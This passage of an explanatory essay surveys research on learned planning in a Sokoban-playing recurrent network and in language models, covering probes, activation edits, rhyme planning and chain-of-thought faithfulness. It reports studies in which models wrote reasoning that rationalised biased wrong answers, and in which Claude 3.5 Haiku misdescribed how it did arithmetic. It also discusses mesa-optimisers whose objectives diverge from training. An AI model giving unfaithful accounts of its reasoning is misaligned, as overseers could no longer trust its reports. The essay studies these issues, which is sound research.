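The paper also claims a *causal* plan representation in the ResNet, but the appendix describes only probes. A probe on all the layers at once reached an F1 score of 84.5 for the boxes' directions, close to the score for the DRC. It also predicted box moves 50 steps ahead with 80% accuracy. Scores for single-layer probes rose through the early layers but never exceeded 63.9, so different layers may hold different parts of the plan. As expected, the plan did not improve as the game went on.

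Bush and colleagues ran the missing interventions on a different ResNet, which has 24 blocks of layers. Their probes for the boxes' routes improved until about the tenth block, and their probes for the player's path improved until about the sixteenth. This suggests that the network first determines the boxes' routes and then the player's path, within one pass. By editing activations in the levels with two routes, the team could make this network take the longer route too.

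The edits worked very well in the first block, although the probes decoded the plan more accurately from later blocks. Bush and colleagues suggest that the network forms a rough plan in the first block and refines it later, so the rough plan is especially easy to change. But the first block is also closest to the input, and the team had to multiply the probe vectors by four. A strong edit there might act like a change to the board itself, and a network using a set of heuristics would respond to that too. The team describes its evidence for the ResNet as preliminary.

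A hidden state is probably not necessary for representing a plan, but it lets the network continue a plan instead of rebuilding it. Guez and colleagues noted that a ResNet cannot save partial planning from one step to the next. In experiments by Taufeeque and colleagues, the DRC solved 76.6% of medium levels and the ResNet solved 59.4%, although the ResNet had more than twice as many parameters. The two designs differ in other ways too, so recurrence may not explain the whole gap. Recurrence puts the DRC somewhere between Leela, which uses a single pass, and a language model that carries its reasoning forward as text.

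Repeated ticks are not essential either. Bush and colleagues trained a version of the DRC with nine layers and one tick per step. It solved 94.2% of new unfiltered levels after a shorter training run, and their probes and interventions worked on some of its layers. It took more game steps to arrive at a plan. Taufeeque and colleagues trained a version with one layer and one tick, which could predict box moves in the near future but was worse at predicting distant ones.

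### Larger levels and other games

The DRC's layers apply the same weights to every square, so they can run on a board of any size, but its final component accepts only boards of the size it was trained on. Taufeeque and colleagues replaced that component with probes that read the next action from the third layer, without retraining the rest of the network. The modified network solved 64 of 484 levels in which both sides were longer than ten squares, including some with three to four times the area and number of boxes of the training levels. One level needed 128 thinking steps. The network could not have memorised these solutions, so whatever it does to form a plan works beyond the training levels. But in a series of long, simple zigzag levels, it solved every size up to 15 × 15 and failed at 16 × 16, however many thinking steps it was given.

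Plans are unusually easy to look for in Sokoban because the DRC's memory has the same layout as the board and each push affects only neighbouring squares, so a network can mark a plan directly on its internal map. Bush and colleagues therefore trained a DRC on Mini PacMan, in which the player eats food in a maze while ghosts chase it. They found little sign of the player marks that had worked in Sokoban. After trying other possibilities, they could decode which squares the player would visit in the next 16 steps. The decoded paths often led to a power pill or an edible ghost, and they changed more than the plans in Sokoban did. They have not established exactly what the network represents, and they report no interventions.

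Simmons-Edler, Berg and colleagues (2025), in *Deep RL Needs Deep Behavior Analysis*, studied recurrent agents in a setting less like a puzzle. The agents live in ForageWorld, a simulated landscape of 96 × 96 squares, and see only a small window of it. They have to find food and water, sleep and avoid predators. They first explore and later return directly to places where they have found food. The team could use an agent's hidden state to predict its position 50 to 100 steps into the past and future better than chance.

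This is weaker evidence of planning than it may seem. Simmons-Edler and colleagues had also trained these agents to report their own position, and without that training the predictions fell to chance. An agent with regular habits may also be fairly predictable from its current position, even if it represents nothing about where it will go. The researchers did not edit the predicted destination to see whether the agent would walk somewhere else. The evidence in Sokoban is much stronger because it includes that test.

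## How does the Sokoban network build a plan, and is that search?

Editing the DRC's hidden state changes which way it pushes a box, so the hidden state contains a plan that the network uses. Those experiments don't show how the network arrives at the plan or whether it considers alternatives. Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues addressed both questions in *Interpreting learned search* (2025) by examining the weights of the network that the 2024 study had probed. The paper appeared at ICLR 2026 as *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*.

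### Where the network keeps the plan

Each layer of the DRC keeps 32 numbers for every square of the board. A channel is one of these numbers taken across all the squares, in effect a map of one kind of information. The team inspected all 96 channels by hand. Twenty are active on squares from which the player will later push a box in a particular direction. Ten do the same for the player's own steps, and 29 combine several directions. The team calls these 59 the path channels. The other 37 mark targets and other objects, pick out the next action, or have no clear meaning.

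Two boxes may cross the same square at different times, one going right and the other later going down. The network handles this with short-term channels, which cover roughly the next 10 steps, and long-term channels, which cover steps 10 to 50. At first, a short-term channel holds "right" and a long-term channel holds "down". While "right" is active, it suppresses the short-term channel for "down". Once the player has pushed the first box off the square, the suppression ends and "down" moves into its short-term channel.

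To test whether the path channels carry the plan from one step to the next, the team replaced these channels' activations with those the network would have computed from the previous board alone, starting with an empty memory. This reduced the solve rate on medium levels by 57.6%. Doing the same to the other 37 channels reduced it by 10.5%. The number of channels does not explain the gap, because treating 37 randomly chosen path channels this way still reduced the solve rate by 41.3%.

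These figures are probably percentages of the original solve rate, not percentage points, since the paper elsewhere describes a network that solves nothing as having dropped by 100%. If so, a network that normally solves 76.6% of medium levels would still solve about 32% without its stored plan. A single step's computation is apparently enough to solve many levels.

The team also edited the channels directly at 10,000 points in the game, using the channels' labels to choose which activations to change. Editing the box and player channels together made the player switch to the intended action in 88.1% of cases. Editing only the box channels worked in 86.3% of cases, and editing only the player channels worked in 53.2%. By the same best-case measure, the earlier box and player probes reached 82.5% and 20.7%. The player channels score lower because they have little influence while the player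 is pushing a box, and the test included those steps.

### Growing a route from both ends

An encoder first prepares the board for the recurrent layers. Its weights, combined with those that follow, detect boxes and targets a few squares away. In a channel for rightward pushes, they activate squares to the right of a box, where the box could go next, and squares to the left of a target, from which a push would bring a box closer to the target. The network therefore starts with short segments at both ends of the routes it needs.

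The recurrent weights then lengthen these segments. Each pair of connected channels has a kernel, a small grid of weights that determines how activity in one channel affects the other on the same square and its neighbours. Linear extension kernels continue a segment in its own direction. If "right" is active on a square, they activate it on the squares immediately to the right and left, so a segment can grow forwards from a box or backwards from a target. Turn extension kernels connect different directions, so a route that goes down can continue to the right. The linear kernels have larger weights, so a segment usually goes straight until something stops it.

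A simplified formula with only two directions shows how these influences combine. Let *R* and *D* be the strengths of "right" and "down" on the square in row *r*, counted from the top, and column *c*, counted from the left. The input to "right" on that square is roughly

$$a\,(R_{r,c-1} + R_{r,c+1}) + b\,(D_{r-1,c} + D_{r,c+1}) + s\,R_{r,c} - w\,D_{r,c} + e_{r,c}$$

The *a* terms extend the segment in a straight line, forwards and backwards. The *b* terms add turns, and *a* is larger than *b*. The *s* term strengthens a direction that is already active, and the *w* term weakens it if a rival direction is active on the same square. *e* stands for what the network detects on the board. It is positive where a segment should start and negative at walls and other places where one should end. Without those negative values, the kernels would extend a route through walls and past its target.

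In the real network, sums of this kind feed into three gates, *i*, *j* and *o*, which control what enters the hidden state. The new activation is approximately

$$h = o \cdot \tanh(\mu + i \cdot j)$$

where *μ* is a constant. It replaces the contents of the LSTM's separate memory cell, which turned out to matter fairly little. When the team set the cell to its average value at the start of every step, the solve rate fell by 21%. Doing the same to any of the three gates left the network unable to solve a single level. The plan thus lasts from tick to tick mainly because the kernels keep rewriting it.

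Taufeeque and colleagues call the extension kernels a transition model, meaning a representation of how each action changes the situation. The kernels encode that a box pushed right ends up one square to the right. But they encode the movement of single boxes, and the network does not combine these movements into a representation of the whole board at a later time.

### Two equally good routes

A small invented level shows how the parts work together. A box stands in the top left corner of a 3 × 3 area with a wall in the middle, and its target is in the bottom right corner. Floor surrounds the area, so the player can get behind the box. The box can reach the target in four pushes, either down and then right or right and then down.

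| | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | box: ↓ and → | → | ↓ |
| Row 2 | ↓ | wall | ↓ |
| Row 3 | → | → | target |

The encoder activates both "down" and "right" on the box's square. It also works back from the target, activating "right" on the square to the target's left and "down" on the square above it. The linear kernels then extend each of these four segments by one square. This completes both routes, and the hidden state now contains all the arrows in the table.

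The box can only move in one direction at a time, so the two arrows on its square conflict. Short-term channels for different directions inhibit each other wherever they are active on the same square, which the team calls a winner-takes-all mechanism. Suppose both directions start with a strength of 0.50, and "down" reinforces itself slightly more than "right". With illustrative weights, and leaving out the extension terms because they are the same for both routes, each update is

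$$D' = 2.04\,D - R, \qquad R' = 2\,R - D$$

with the results kept between 0 and 1. The strengths then develop as follows:

| Update | Down | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.52 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.56 | 0.48 |
| 3 | 0.66 | 0.40 |
| 4 | 0.96 | 0.13 |
| 5 | 1.00 | 0.00 |

A 2% difference in one weight settles the choice within five updates. The route that starts with "right" loses its support at the box and fades.

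The team observed the same sequence in a real level with two equal routes. Both were visible during the network's first step, and "down" won on the box's square during the second. A stronger connection from the "down" channel to itself broke the tie in that level too. When the team set the kernels between the "down" and "right" channels to zero, both routes remained active. The long-term channels are not part of this competition, so a plan for later can persist while the network chooses the next push.

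### Erasing a route that fails

Sometimes the stronger direction leads to a dead end. The team studied this in a 20 × 20 level, where the network was extending a route backwards from the target. At a junction, the route could continue straight up the board or turn to the side. (Because the route grew backwards, its upward part consisted of "down" arrows, for a box that would come from above.) The linear kernels are stronger than the turning ones, so the route went straight on. It turned at a wall and then ran into another wall.

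Wall squares produce strongly negative activations in the path channels. The extension kernels pass on negative values as well as positive ones, so the negative value spread back along the failed segment to the junction. There it weakened the previously dominant direction, and the alternative became active. The new segment eventually met the one growing forwards from the box, completing the route.

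To check this explanation, the team forced the negative activations near the second wall to be positive. The network then kept the failed segment and planned a route straight through the wall. The team repeated the test in 512 levels, wherever part of a plan had lost more than half its strength in one step next to a negative square. Making that square positive prevented the loss in 85.1% of cases in the long-term channels and 48.9% in the short-term ones. The team's explanation for the difference is that negative values in short-term channels also come from competition between directions and from rules that prevent the player from getting boxes stuck.

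The finished route describes how a box moves, and the network must still compute the player's moves. A kernel copies each "down" arrow from a box channel into a player channel, one square higher, where the player must stand to make the push. The player channels extend a path from the player to that square. Other channels then pick out the arrow on the player's current square, and the network's final component turns it into an action. After the move, the encoder detects the new positions and erases the arrow the player has just followed. The player's path depends on the box's route, which helps explain why editing a box's direction in the earlier experiments often steered the player better than editing the player's own path.

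### How much of the network does this explain?

The mechanism explains why the network fails on zigzag levels larger than 15 × 15. The 2025 study found that activations fade as a route gets longer, so more time does not help if the signal disappears before it reaches the other end. The network had trained only on 10 × 10 boards, where its kernels never had to carry a route very far.

The team therefore multiplied the kernels that update the hidden state by 1.2. Without retraining, the network then solved zigzag levels up to 25 × 25. It also solved the dead-end level at 40 × 40, whereas the original network had failed it at 30 × 30. With a factor of 1.4, the plan for the 40 × 40 level got stuck in a loop and activations elsewhere changed chaotically. A stronger signal travels further but makes a wrong route harder to erase. The result fits the proposed mechanism but doesn't isolate the extension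 kernels as the cause, because strengthening only the kernels of the path channels worked less well.

The same structures appeared in four more DRCs that the team trained from different random starting weights. An automatic method found 28 to 36 planning channels in each, compared with 38 in the original network. All four had similar linear extension kernels, and most had a clear winner-takes-all pattern. In the original network, that pattern was in place after 19 million of the 2 billion training steps. So training a DRC on Sokoban seems to produce this mechanism reliably. But the DRC's architecture favours it, because each layer can pass detailed information only to neighbouring squares. A transformer might learn something quite different.

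The description also simplifies the network. The clean extension patterns are averages over many kernels, and most of the individual kernels between "down" channels for boxes do not show the ideal pattern. Twenty-one channels have no label. The team cannot explain what determines when the network leaves one box to work on another, which it sometimes does to save walking. Moving the player by one square or slightly changing the shape of an obstacle can also change its plan for no apparent reason.

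### Does the network search?

Bush and colleagues had already described the DRC's method as parallelised bidirectional search. In the plans they decoded, routes grew forwards from boxes and backwards from targets, several at a time. The network sometimes abandoned a direct route that was blocked, or assigned a box to a different target. It also planned routes for boxes in levels with no player. They based this description on examples and presented it as qualitative evidence. The kernels now show how such a process could work.

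In 2024, Taufeeque and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion, with low confidence. They saw the network revise its plans, but did not find two plans represented at the same time, a mechanism for comparing plans, or a representation of each plan's value. The thinking time a level required also did not correlate with the number of positions examined by A*, a standard search algorithm that repeatedly extends the most promising route found so far.

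The later findings make these negative results less surprising. The 2024 probes used data that left out the first five steps of each level, and in the example with two equal routes, the routes coexist only during the first few steps. A* examines positions one after another, so its work grows with the number of alternatives. The DRC extends all its segments at once, so its thinking time should depend more on the length of the routes. The 2024 study did find that extra thinking helped more in levels with longer solutions.

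Whether the mechanism counts as search depends on what it means to evaluate a plan. The DRC generates competing routes and eliminates all but one. The routes directly suppress each other, unlike the candidate moves in Leela's network. A wall counts against a route, and this information travels back to the junction where the route began, so in that sense the network evaluates whether the route gets through. The 2024 definition allows partial plans and rough evaluation, so the DRC arguably searches for a route for each box.

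The case that the network searches for a solution to the whole level is weaker. It handles each box separately, and each layer has its own version of the plan. The mechanism does not score complete sets of routes, so it does not explain how the network avoids a route that suits one box but traps another. Much of that avoidance may come from the rules that prevent boxes from getting stuck, which the team mentions but has not worked out.

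### Strong routes and short routes

The 2025 paper compares the strength of a route's activations to a value function, which in reinforcement learning estimates the reward still to come. The comparison has some basis, because strength spreads along a route, drops if the route hits an obstacle and determines which route the network selects. But if strength estimated reward, it should also be lower for longer routes, because every step in Sokoban reduces the reward by 0.1.

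The team tested this in a level where a box could reach its target by a route of 13 squares or one of 7. They wrote both routes into the initial hidden state, each stopping two squares short of the target. The network completed both and then chose the longer one, which had reached the target with higher activation. When the team instead left the longer route three squares short and the shorter one two, the network chose the shorter one. The longer route takes at least six extra steps, which lowers the reward by at least 0.6, but the mechanism did not factor this in.

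The network normally takes short routes because its kernels extend every segment at about the same speed, so the shortest route usually connects first. Taufeeque and colleagues conclude that the path channels do not encode a plan's length as part of its value. They think the DRC's separate estimate of future reward probably comes from counting the active squares in the path channels. That estimate would depend on the plan's length, but on this account the network computes it from the plan and does not use it to choose between routes.

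The researchers have described this part of their finding more cautiously elsewhere. In their ICLR slides, *Reverse-engineering a neural network that plans*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues write of "sort of a value function". In the abstract of the published version, Taufeeque and colleagues describe a "planning-like algorithm" without mentioning a value function, and claim to have found only part of a transition model.

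### Is the DRC a mesa-optimiser?

The question of value bears on the 2025 paper's larger claim that the DRC is a mesa-optimiser. The term comes from Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019). *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* calls a system an optimiser if it searches internally through possibilities, such as plans, for those that score high on an objective explicitly represented within the system. Training is an optimiser because it searches for weights that score well. If training produces a network that is also an optimiser, that network is a mesa-optimiser and its objective is the mesa-objective. The mesa-objective might match the training objective on familiar inputs but diverge from it on new ones, and the network could then competently pursue something its designers did not intend.

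This definition depends on what happens inside a system. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle, but only its designer searched for a way to do so. Evan Hubinger stressed on the podcast AXRP (2021) that the definition is mechanistic. Strong play and a benefit from thinking time are therefore not enough to make the DRC a mesa-optimiser. *Pacing Outside the Box*, the post that announced the 2024 study, already called it one, even though the study leaned towards the view that the network does not search.

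The 2025 paper has much better grounds because it describes a mechanism. Taufeeque and colleagues write that it settles whether agentic mesa-optimisers exist. They contrast the DRC with transformers that, according to earlier work, solve small regression problems internally, and they consider that hardly agentic. If choosing among routes counts as search, the DRC meets that part of the definition.

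It is more doubtful that the network meets the requirement of an explicitly represented objective. Some channels mark the targets, and the network builds routes back from them, so the goal of getting boxes to targets is part of the mechanism. But the network does not score each option against that goal and compare the scores. Its criterion for choosing is spread over the kernels that extend, block and suppress routes. The team regards the missing per-step penalty as a harmless difference between the learned value function and the training reward, but it could also mean that the network has no represented objective in which such a penalty could appear.

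The experiment with the two routes also illustrates Hubinger and colleagues' distinction between the mesa-objective and the behavioural objective, the one an observer would infer from a system's actions. Someone who watched the DRC play would conclude that it prefers short routes. But the network contains no such preference, only a process that usually completes short routes first. When the experimenters gave the long route a head start, the apparent preference disappeared.

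A simpler network suggests that the definition requires little. *A recurrent CNN finds maze paths by filling dead ends*, a post on work at the research organisation FAR AI that led to the Sokoban studies, describes a network that solves mazes with only one path between any two points. The network appears to mark the dead ends as negative and spread these marks until only the path is left. The post calls it technically a learned optimiser, because it can connect any two points, but says that its range of goals is too limited to reveal much about more capable mesa-optimisers. The DRC is a better example because it can choose between several open routes and recover from a bad choice, though its known goals are still confined to moving boxes and the player around a board.

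An experimenter could test whether the goal is a separate part of the mechanism by editing the channels that mark targets to mark an ordinary floor square instead. If the network then planned a route to that square, the result would strengthen the case that it represents its objective explicitly. Taufeeque and colleagues hope researchers will be able to find and correct goals this way in language-model agents, if those agents also search internally.

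Even if the DRC qualifies as a mesa-optimiser, the label implies less about agency than it might seem to. Hubinger and colleagues use the term for the network itself when it runs an optimisation process, not for a smaller agent that has emerged inside it. They assume that search gives a system enough structure to have a coherent objective, but add that it is unclear whether search is necessary or sufficient for this.

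## How do language models plan across generated tokens?

The DRC carries its plan from one step of the game to the next in a hidden state that it repeatedly updates. A language model can store activations that later passes use, or it can write its plan as text. Researchers call both planning, although the evidence for them is very different.

### One token per pass

A language model computes a probability for every token that could come next. The program running it picks one, adds it to the text and runs the network again on the longer text, so a line of eight tokens takes eight passes.

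Later passes can reuse work from earlier ones. In a language model, unlike in Leela's network, attention at one position can read only from that position and the ones before it. If *h*<sub>ℓ,i</sub> is the list of numbers for position *i* after layer *ℓ*, and *F*<sub>ℓ</sub> stands for that layer's computation, then

$$h_{\ell,i} = F_\ell(h_{\ell-1,1},\, h_{\ell-1,2},\, \dots,\, h_{\ell-1,i})$$

New tokens never change the activations at earlier positions, so the program stores what attention needs from them instead of recomputing it. When a model writes the last word of a line, it can still use activations from before the line began.

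Each layer reads what the layer below it produced at earlier positions. A result that first appears after layer 40 is therefore available to later passes only from layer 41 upwards, and can return to the first layer only as a token. A token holds much less information than the stored activations. The open model Qwen3-32B chooses each token from a vocabulary of 151,936, or about 17 bits, while it computes 5,120 numbers per position in each of its 64 layers.

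*What's the Plan?* (Maar, Paperno and colleagues, 2026) calls planning implicit if the plan is in the model's activations and explicit if it is in the model's output. A rhyme the model selects before writing the line would be an implicit plan. A chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes before its answer, can contain an explicit plan.

### Preparing for later tokens

Activations from one pass often help later passes, but the model may not have computed them for that purpose. Wu, Morris and Levine (2024), in *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?*, distinguish two explanations. In *pre-caching*, the model computes some information that doesn't help with the next token but will help with later ones. On the *breadcrumbs* hypothesis, the model computes only what helps with the next token, and the same information happens to be useful in later passes.

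Training can encourage pre-caching because it reduces the total prediction error across all positions, and the computation at one position affects later errors through the stored activations. Wu and colleagues removed the influence of later errors by training "myopic" models, which could still read earlier activations but had each pass adjusted only for its own prediction. The advantage of ordinary models over myopic ones measures how much pre-caching helps.

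They first built a task that rewards pre-caching. The model receives a random number *x*<sub>n</sub> at each position and must output

$$y_n = \begin{cases} \sum_{i=1}^{10} \sin(10\,x_{n-i}) & \text{with probability } p\\ x_n & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

The sine of the current number is not needed at its own position but may be needed at any of the next ten. An input signals when the earlier sines are needed, which happens with probability *p* at each position. With *p* at 0.3, a two-layer transformer reached an error of 0.003 with ordinary training and 1.03 with myopic training, while always answering zero gives 1.26. Probes confirmed that the ordinarily trained model computed each sine as soon as the number arrived, even when *p* was 0.01 and about 90% of the sines were never needed.

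The difference was much smaller on ordinary text. The small version of GPT-2 had a prediction error of 3.28 with ordinary training and 3.40 with myopic training, which means that the ordinary model gave the correct token about 13% more probability on average. A version that could not read earlier positions had an error of 5.33. Small models therefore depend heavily on earlier activations, but mostly as breadcrumbs. In a series of models with up to 2.8 billion parameters, pre-caching became more important as size increased.

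A model can pre-cache without planning. For example, a stored sine prepares for a later calculation without specifying any future output. A model may also represent a later word because it helps predict the next token, which myopic training could produce too. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) therefore defines latent planning by what a representation causes. A representation of a later word must cause the model both to produce that word (forward planning) and to write a context that suits it (backward planning, the counterpart of look-ahead in chess). After "The capital of Texas", a model may already represent Austin, but this would not be backward planning because the model would write "is" next in any case.

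### Choosing a rhyme before writing the line

The best-known evidence for latent planning is in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025). The researchers gave Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model that Anthropic released in 2024, the first line of a couplet about a man who saw a carrot "and had to grab it". The model continued, "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". A model could produce this line by improvising until it needed a rhyme, or by choosing the rhyme first and writing towards it.

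Lindsey and colleagues replaced part of the network with a vocabulary of 30 million features, much as Lin and colleagues later did for chess, and traced which features led to "rabbit". Important features were active on the line break, before the model had written any of the second line. Features for the sound of "grab it" activated features for both "rabbit" and "habit". The "rabbit" features then promoted the final word and, through features for comparisons, the word "like" in the middle of the line.

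The team tested this by suppressing the "rabbit" features at the line break. The model then tended to end the line with "habit" and changed the words leading up to it. They also suppressed both candidates and added a feature for "green", taken from another poem. Of the positions they tried, this changed the final word only at the line break. In a random sample of 25 poems, adding "rabbit" or "green" made the model end its line with the chosen word in 70% of cases. After a first line ending in "light", for example, it wrote about a meadow's "verdant green".

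The model rewrote the whole line to suit the new ending, which meets both of Hanna and Ameisen's conditions. But it followed the inserted plan even though "green" does not rhyme with "light", so the experiment provides no evidence that the model checks a plan before following it. Lindsey and colleagues also found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined. In the others, their features may have missed the plan, or the model may not have had one.

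Finding both candidates active does not show that the model compared them, either. *Before the Choice* (2026) cites work by Ustaomeroglu and others, who found that language models retain information about correct continuations they do not use. It warns that a probe may find such alternatives even if the model never computed what would follow from them.

### Where is the plan in other models?

Outside researchers cannot repeat the Haiku experiment because Anthropic has not released the model's weights. In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui (2026) looked for the same mechanism in three families of open models, Qwen3, Gemma-3 and Llama-3, ranging from 0.6 to 70 billion parameters. They trained linear probes on 1,000 couplets to predict the rhyme word from earlier activations. In the largest model of each family, probes on the line break predicted the rhyme word much better than probes on the first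 words of the second line, although those words are closer to the rhyme. In Gemma-3, this gap in accuracy grew from 0.11 in the smallest model to 0.38 in the largest. In ordinary prose, probes predicted a token eight positions ahead no better than word frequencies did.

Ma and Rui then used activation patching. One prompt ended its first line with "fright" and another with "fear". They replaced the activations at one position in the first prompt with activations from the second, and counted how often the line the model generated rhymed with "fear". The table shows the results across five such prompt pairs when they replaced the activations in all layers at once.

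| Model | Patch at the last word of the first line | Patch at the line break |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 76% | 1% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 75% | 2% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 90% | 0% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 85% | 67% |

Only Gemma-3-27B used the information at the line break. At around layer 30 in that model, patches on the last word stop working and patches on the line break start to work, reaching 63% at layer 33. Five attention heads carry most of the information from the last word to the line break. With only five pairs, the 63% is uncertain (the 95% interval runs from 48% to 78%), but the contrast with the other models is clear. The probes also found the rhyme at the line break in Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B, but those models did not use it there. Attention may simply have copied the sound of the first line's last word to the next position.

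Other studies largely agree. Maar and colleagues steered 23 versions of open models and found a pronounced effect at the line break only in Gemma-3-27B and the older Gemma-2-9B. Gemma-2-9B is smaller than several models without the effect, so size alone does not explain the difference. *Planning or Improvisation?* (2026) found that the line break had no effect on the rhyme in any of its tests on open models.

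These results do not rule out planning in the other models, since a plan could form elsewhere. But patching the last word of the first line is almost the same as changing the word itself. If the second line then rhymes with the new word, the model must be using that word's sound, though perhaps only when it picks the rhyme. To show planning, an experimenter has to look at the words between the two rhyming words.

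### Does latent planning grow with size?

Hanna and Ameisen first tested whether models plan one word ahead. A model that completes "Someone who handles financial records is" has to write "an" if the next word will be "accountant". In the Qwen3 family, the models with 0.6 and 1.7 billion parameters always wrote "a". Larger models did better, and the 14-billion-parameter model wrote "an" in more than 80% of the cases that called for it. In a similar test, models had to say how many dogs remain when four of five leave. Some smaller models could work out the answer but still wrote "there are 1 dog".

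The 14-billion-parameter model had features for "accountant" that were active before it wrote the article. Ablating these features made it choose "an" less often. Multiplying such features by five in the 4- and 8-billion-parameter models made them choose "an" much more often in cases they had previously got wrong, so the smaller models have part of the mechanism but often fail to activate it strongly enough. The features worked mostly through other features that promote the article, and their effect was much weaker when the team held those fixed.

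Couplets were harder, and the 14-billion-parameter model rhymed correctly about 60% of the time. Near the end of the second line, features that detect the approaching end caused attention to retrieve the rhyme sound from the first line, which is closer to improvisation than to what Haiku did. When the team edited the sound features at the end of the first line, the larger models produced the new rhyme in about 40% of cases. But the altered lines did not make the new rhyme any easier to reach than the original lines did. Hanna and Ameisen conclude that the models plan forward in couplets but show little backward planning. They found some features that prepare a short phrase, such as "in the night", but only in a small minority of couplets.

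Maar and colleagues reached a more positive conclusion, finding evidence of planning in models as small as one billion parameters. They removed the first line of each finished couplet and the last word of the second, then had the model supply that word again. Without the first line, the model has no direct clue to the rhyme. All the models still produced the right rhyme more often than chance, so the earlier words in the second line must have been leading towards it. Steering the model towards a different rhyme also changed the words before it. When the team steered Gemma-2-9B from a rhyme on "wing" to one on "light", the second half of the line changed from "where true joy will sing" to "bathed in a golden light".

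Hanna and Ameisen left the first line in place, so the model could get the rhyme from it regardless of the words in between, and their test might miss a weak influence from those middle words. Removing the first line makes that influence easier to detect, but the middle words may suggest "light" through their meaning rather than through rhyme. Maar and colleagues made their steering vector from the average activations of many lines with the same rhyme, so it may also include meaning those lines share. In the examples they examined in Gemma-2-9B, the two attention heads that carry the rhyme also acted mainly towards the end of the line. The two studies are therefore compatible if most of these models prepare the last few words and few choose an ending before they start the line.

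Both studies found that planning improves with model size, and Maar and colleagues found more of it after instruction tuning, further training that teaches a model to follow requests. All these models are well behind today's strongest, so the trend is more informative than how much these particular models plan.

### Plans written out as text

Hanna and Ameisen suggest that training on existing text might teach little planning because the text supplies every next token. A model that fails to prepare for "accountant" and predicts "a" makes one error, then receives the correct "an" anyway. In reinforcement learning, a model continues from its own tokens, so an early mistake can spoil the rest of the answer, which may create more pressure to plan.

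Reinforcement learning has also produced reasoning models, which write long chains of thought. One common method, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), has the model write several responses to the same problem, scores them, and makes the tokens in the above-average responses more likely. The score usually depends on the final answer, not on each step. If proposing a step, checking it and abandoning it when it fails tends to lead to correct answers, training will make the model do this more often.

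After writing a candidate step, the model can use later passes to work out what follows from that step and the problem. If the result is bad, it can write that the step fails and propose another. It cannot delete the failed step, so it has to read both the step and its rejection in later passes. Writing also lets the model spend more computation on harder problems. Maar and colleagues cite an objection by Kambhampati and others that a system that takes constant time per token cannot be reasoning in a principled way. This objection is weaker when applied to a whole response, because a model that writes more runs more passes before it answers.

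Nagar and Tan (2026), in *Reasoning or Pattern Exploitation?*, used GRPO to train three small language models to play tic-tac-toe. The models wrote their reasoning before each move and earned reward for the right format, a legal move and the best move. The strongest model, with 1.5 billion parameters, chose an optimal move in 75.6% of positions. Before this training, it chose one in only 8.0% despite having to write its reasoning in the same format, so writing before moving was not enough on its own to produce good play.

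In one position, the trained model played O and wrote an explicit plan:

| | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | O | O | X |
| Row 2 | X | X | |
| Row 3 | | O | X |

The model wrote that O should take the empty square in row 2 to force a win, because X would then have to block in the centre. It misstated the number of pieces and the contents of the rows, but a complete search of the game confirmed that the move was optimal. In another position, with one O and six empty squares, it wrote that the board had two Os and one empty square, and again chose an optimal move. Nagar and Tan conclude that the model tries to look ahead in text, but that the text often does not match the board.

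The optimal moves are weaker evidence of hidden competence than they seem. In the position above, X threatens to win on both empty squares, so O loses either way and both moves count as optimal. The plan is also impossible, since X already holds the centre. In the other position, O can draw by taking any of the four corners, so a random move has a two-in-three chance of being optimal. Nagar and Tan calculate that in positions with at most two legal moves, random play finds an optimal one 76% of the time.

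A third example is more convincing. X had three legal moves, and only the centre was optimal, because it completed the middle row. The model chose the centre, but wrote that it could win along a diagonal on which O already held a corner. This reason was wrong, but it still pointed to the centre, so the model may have taken its move from the text.

### Does the written plan produce the answer?

Every token in a chain of thought becomes input to the forward passes that produce the answer, but the model doesn't necessarily use the text's meaning and may benefit only from the extra passes. Wu and colleagues cite work by Pfau and others on models that compute while producing meaningless filler tokens, and Wu and colleagues' own multiplication experiments suggest that pre-caching makes this possible. The model may also have computed its answer before generating the chain of thought.

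Maar and colleagues point to evidence for this last possibility. In 2023, Turpin and others biased models towards wrong answers and found that the models often wrote chains of thought that rationalised those answers. In 2025, Chen and others found the same problem in newer reasoning models. Maar and colleagues interpret this as implicit planning: the model already represents the answer and writes reasoning that leads to it, much as Haiku wrote a line that led to "rabbit". But if the bias comes from the prompt, the model can read it at every step, so its reasoning might instead drift gradually towards the wrong answer.

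The explanation a model writes after giving an answer can be wrong about how it reached that answer. Lindsey and colleagues found that Haiku added 36 and 59 by estimating a sum near 92 while separately working out that the last digit was 5. When they asked how it got 95, it described adding the ones and carrying the 1, as schools teach. They suggest that the model learned to explain by imitating explanations in its training data, and learned to add by a different process.

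The most direct test of a written plan is to edit it, as experimenters did with the plan in the DRC's hidden state. In the tic-tac-toe position with one winning square, an experimenter could replace every mention of the centre in the reasoning with another square and see whether the move changes. Nagar and Tan instead took pairs of boards with different best moves and copied the activations at the answer position from one to the other. At layer 25 of 28, this made the model play the other board's best move in 66 of 100 pairs, compared with 10 without the copying. This shows that the choice is present late in the pass that outputs the move, but not whether it came from the board or from the written reasoning. Their probes for strategic situations, which did not improve with training, read the last token of the prompt, before the model had written anything.

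The choice of tokens must affect the answer when a calculation has more dependent steps than the network has layers. Within the stored activations, information can only move up through the layers, so the model has to pass some intermediate results through the tokens it generates. Filler tokens cannot carry these results because they are the same whatever the results are. Even when the model depends on the text, it may use the tokens in a way that differs from what they mean to a reader. A tic-tac-toe move may need so few steps that the model can find it in one forward pass and write almost anything beforehand.

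## Is planning inside a pass different in kind from planning in tokens?

Leela's network gets one pass per move, so unlike a language model it cannot carry intermediate results forward in text. Comparing it with the DRC's hidden state and the full Leela engine's search program can help show whether its look-ahead is the same process as planning in tokens, only in a smaller space, or different in kind.

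### Four places to work out a plan

| | Leela's network | DRC | Language model writing text | Full Leela engine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What carries the plan | Activations in one pass | A hidden state that lasts for the whole level | The text so far and the stored activations | A tree of positions, visits and values |
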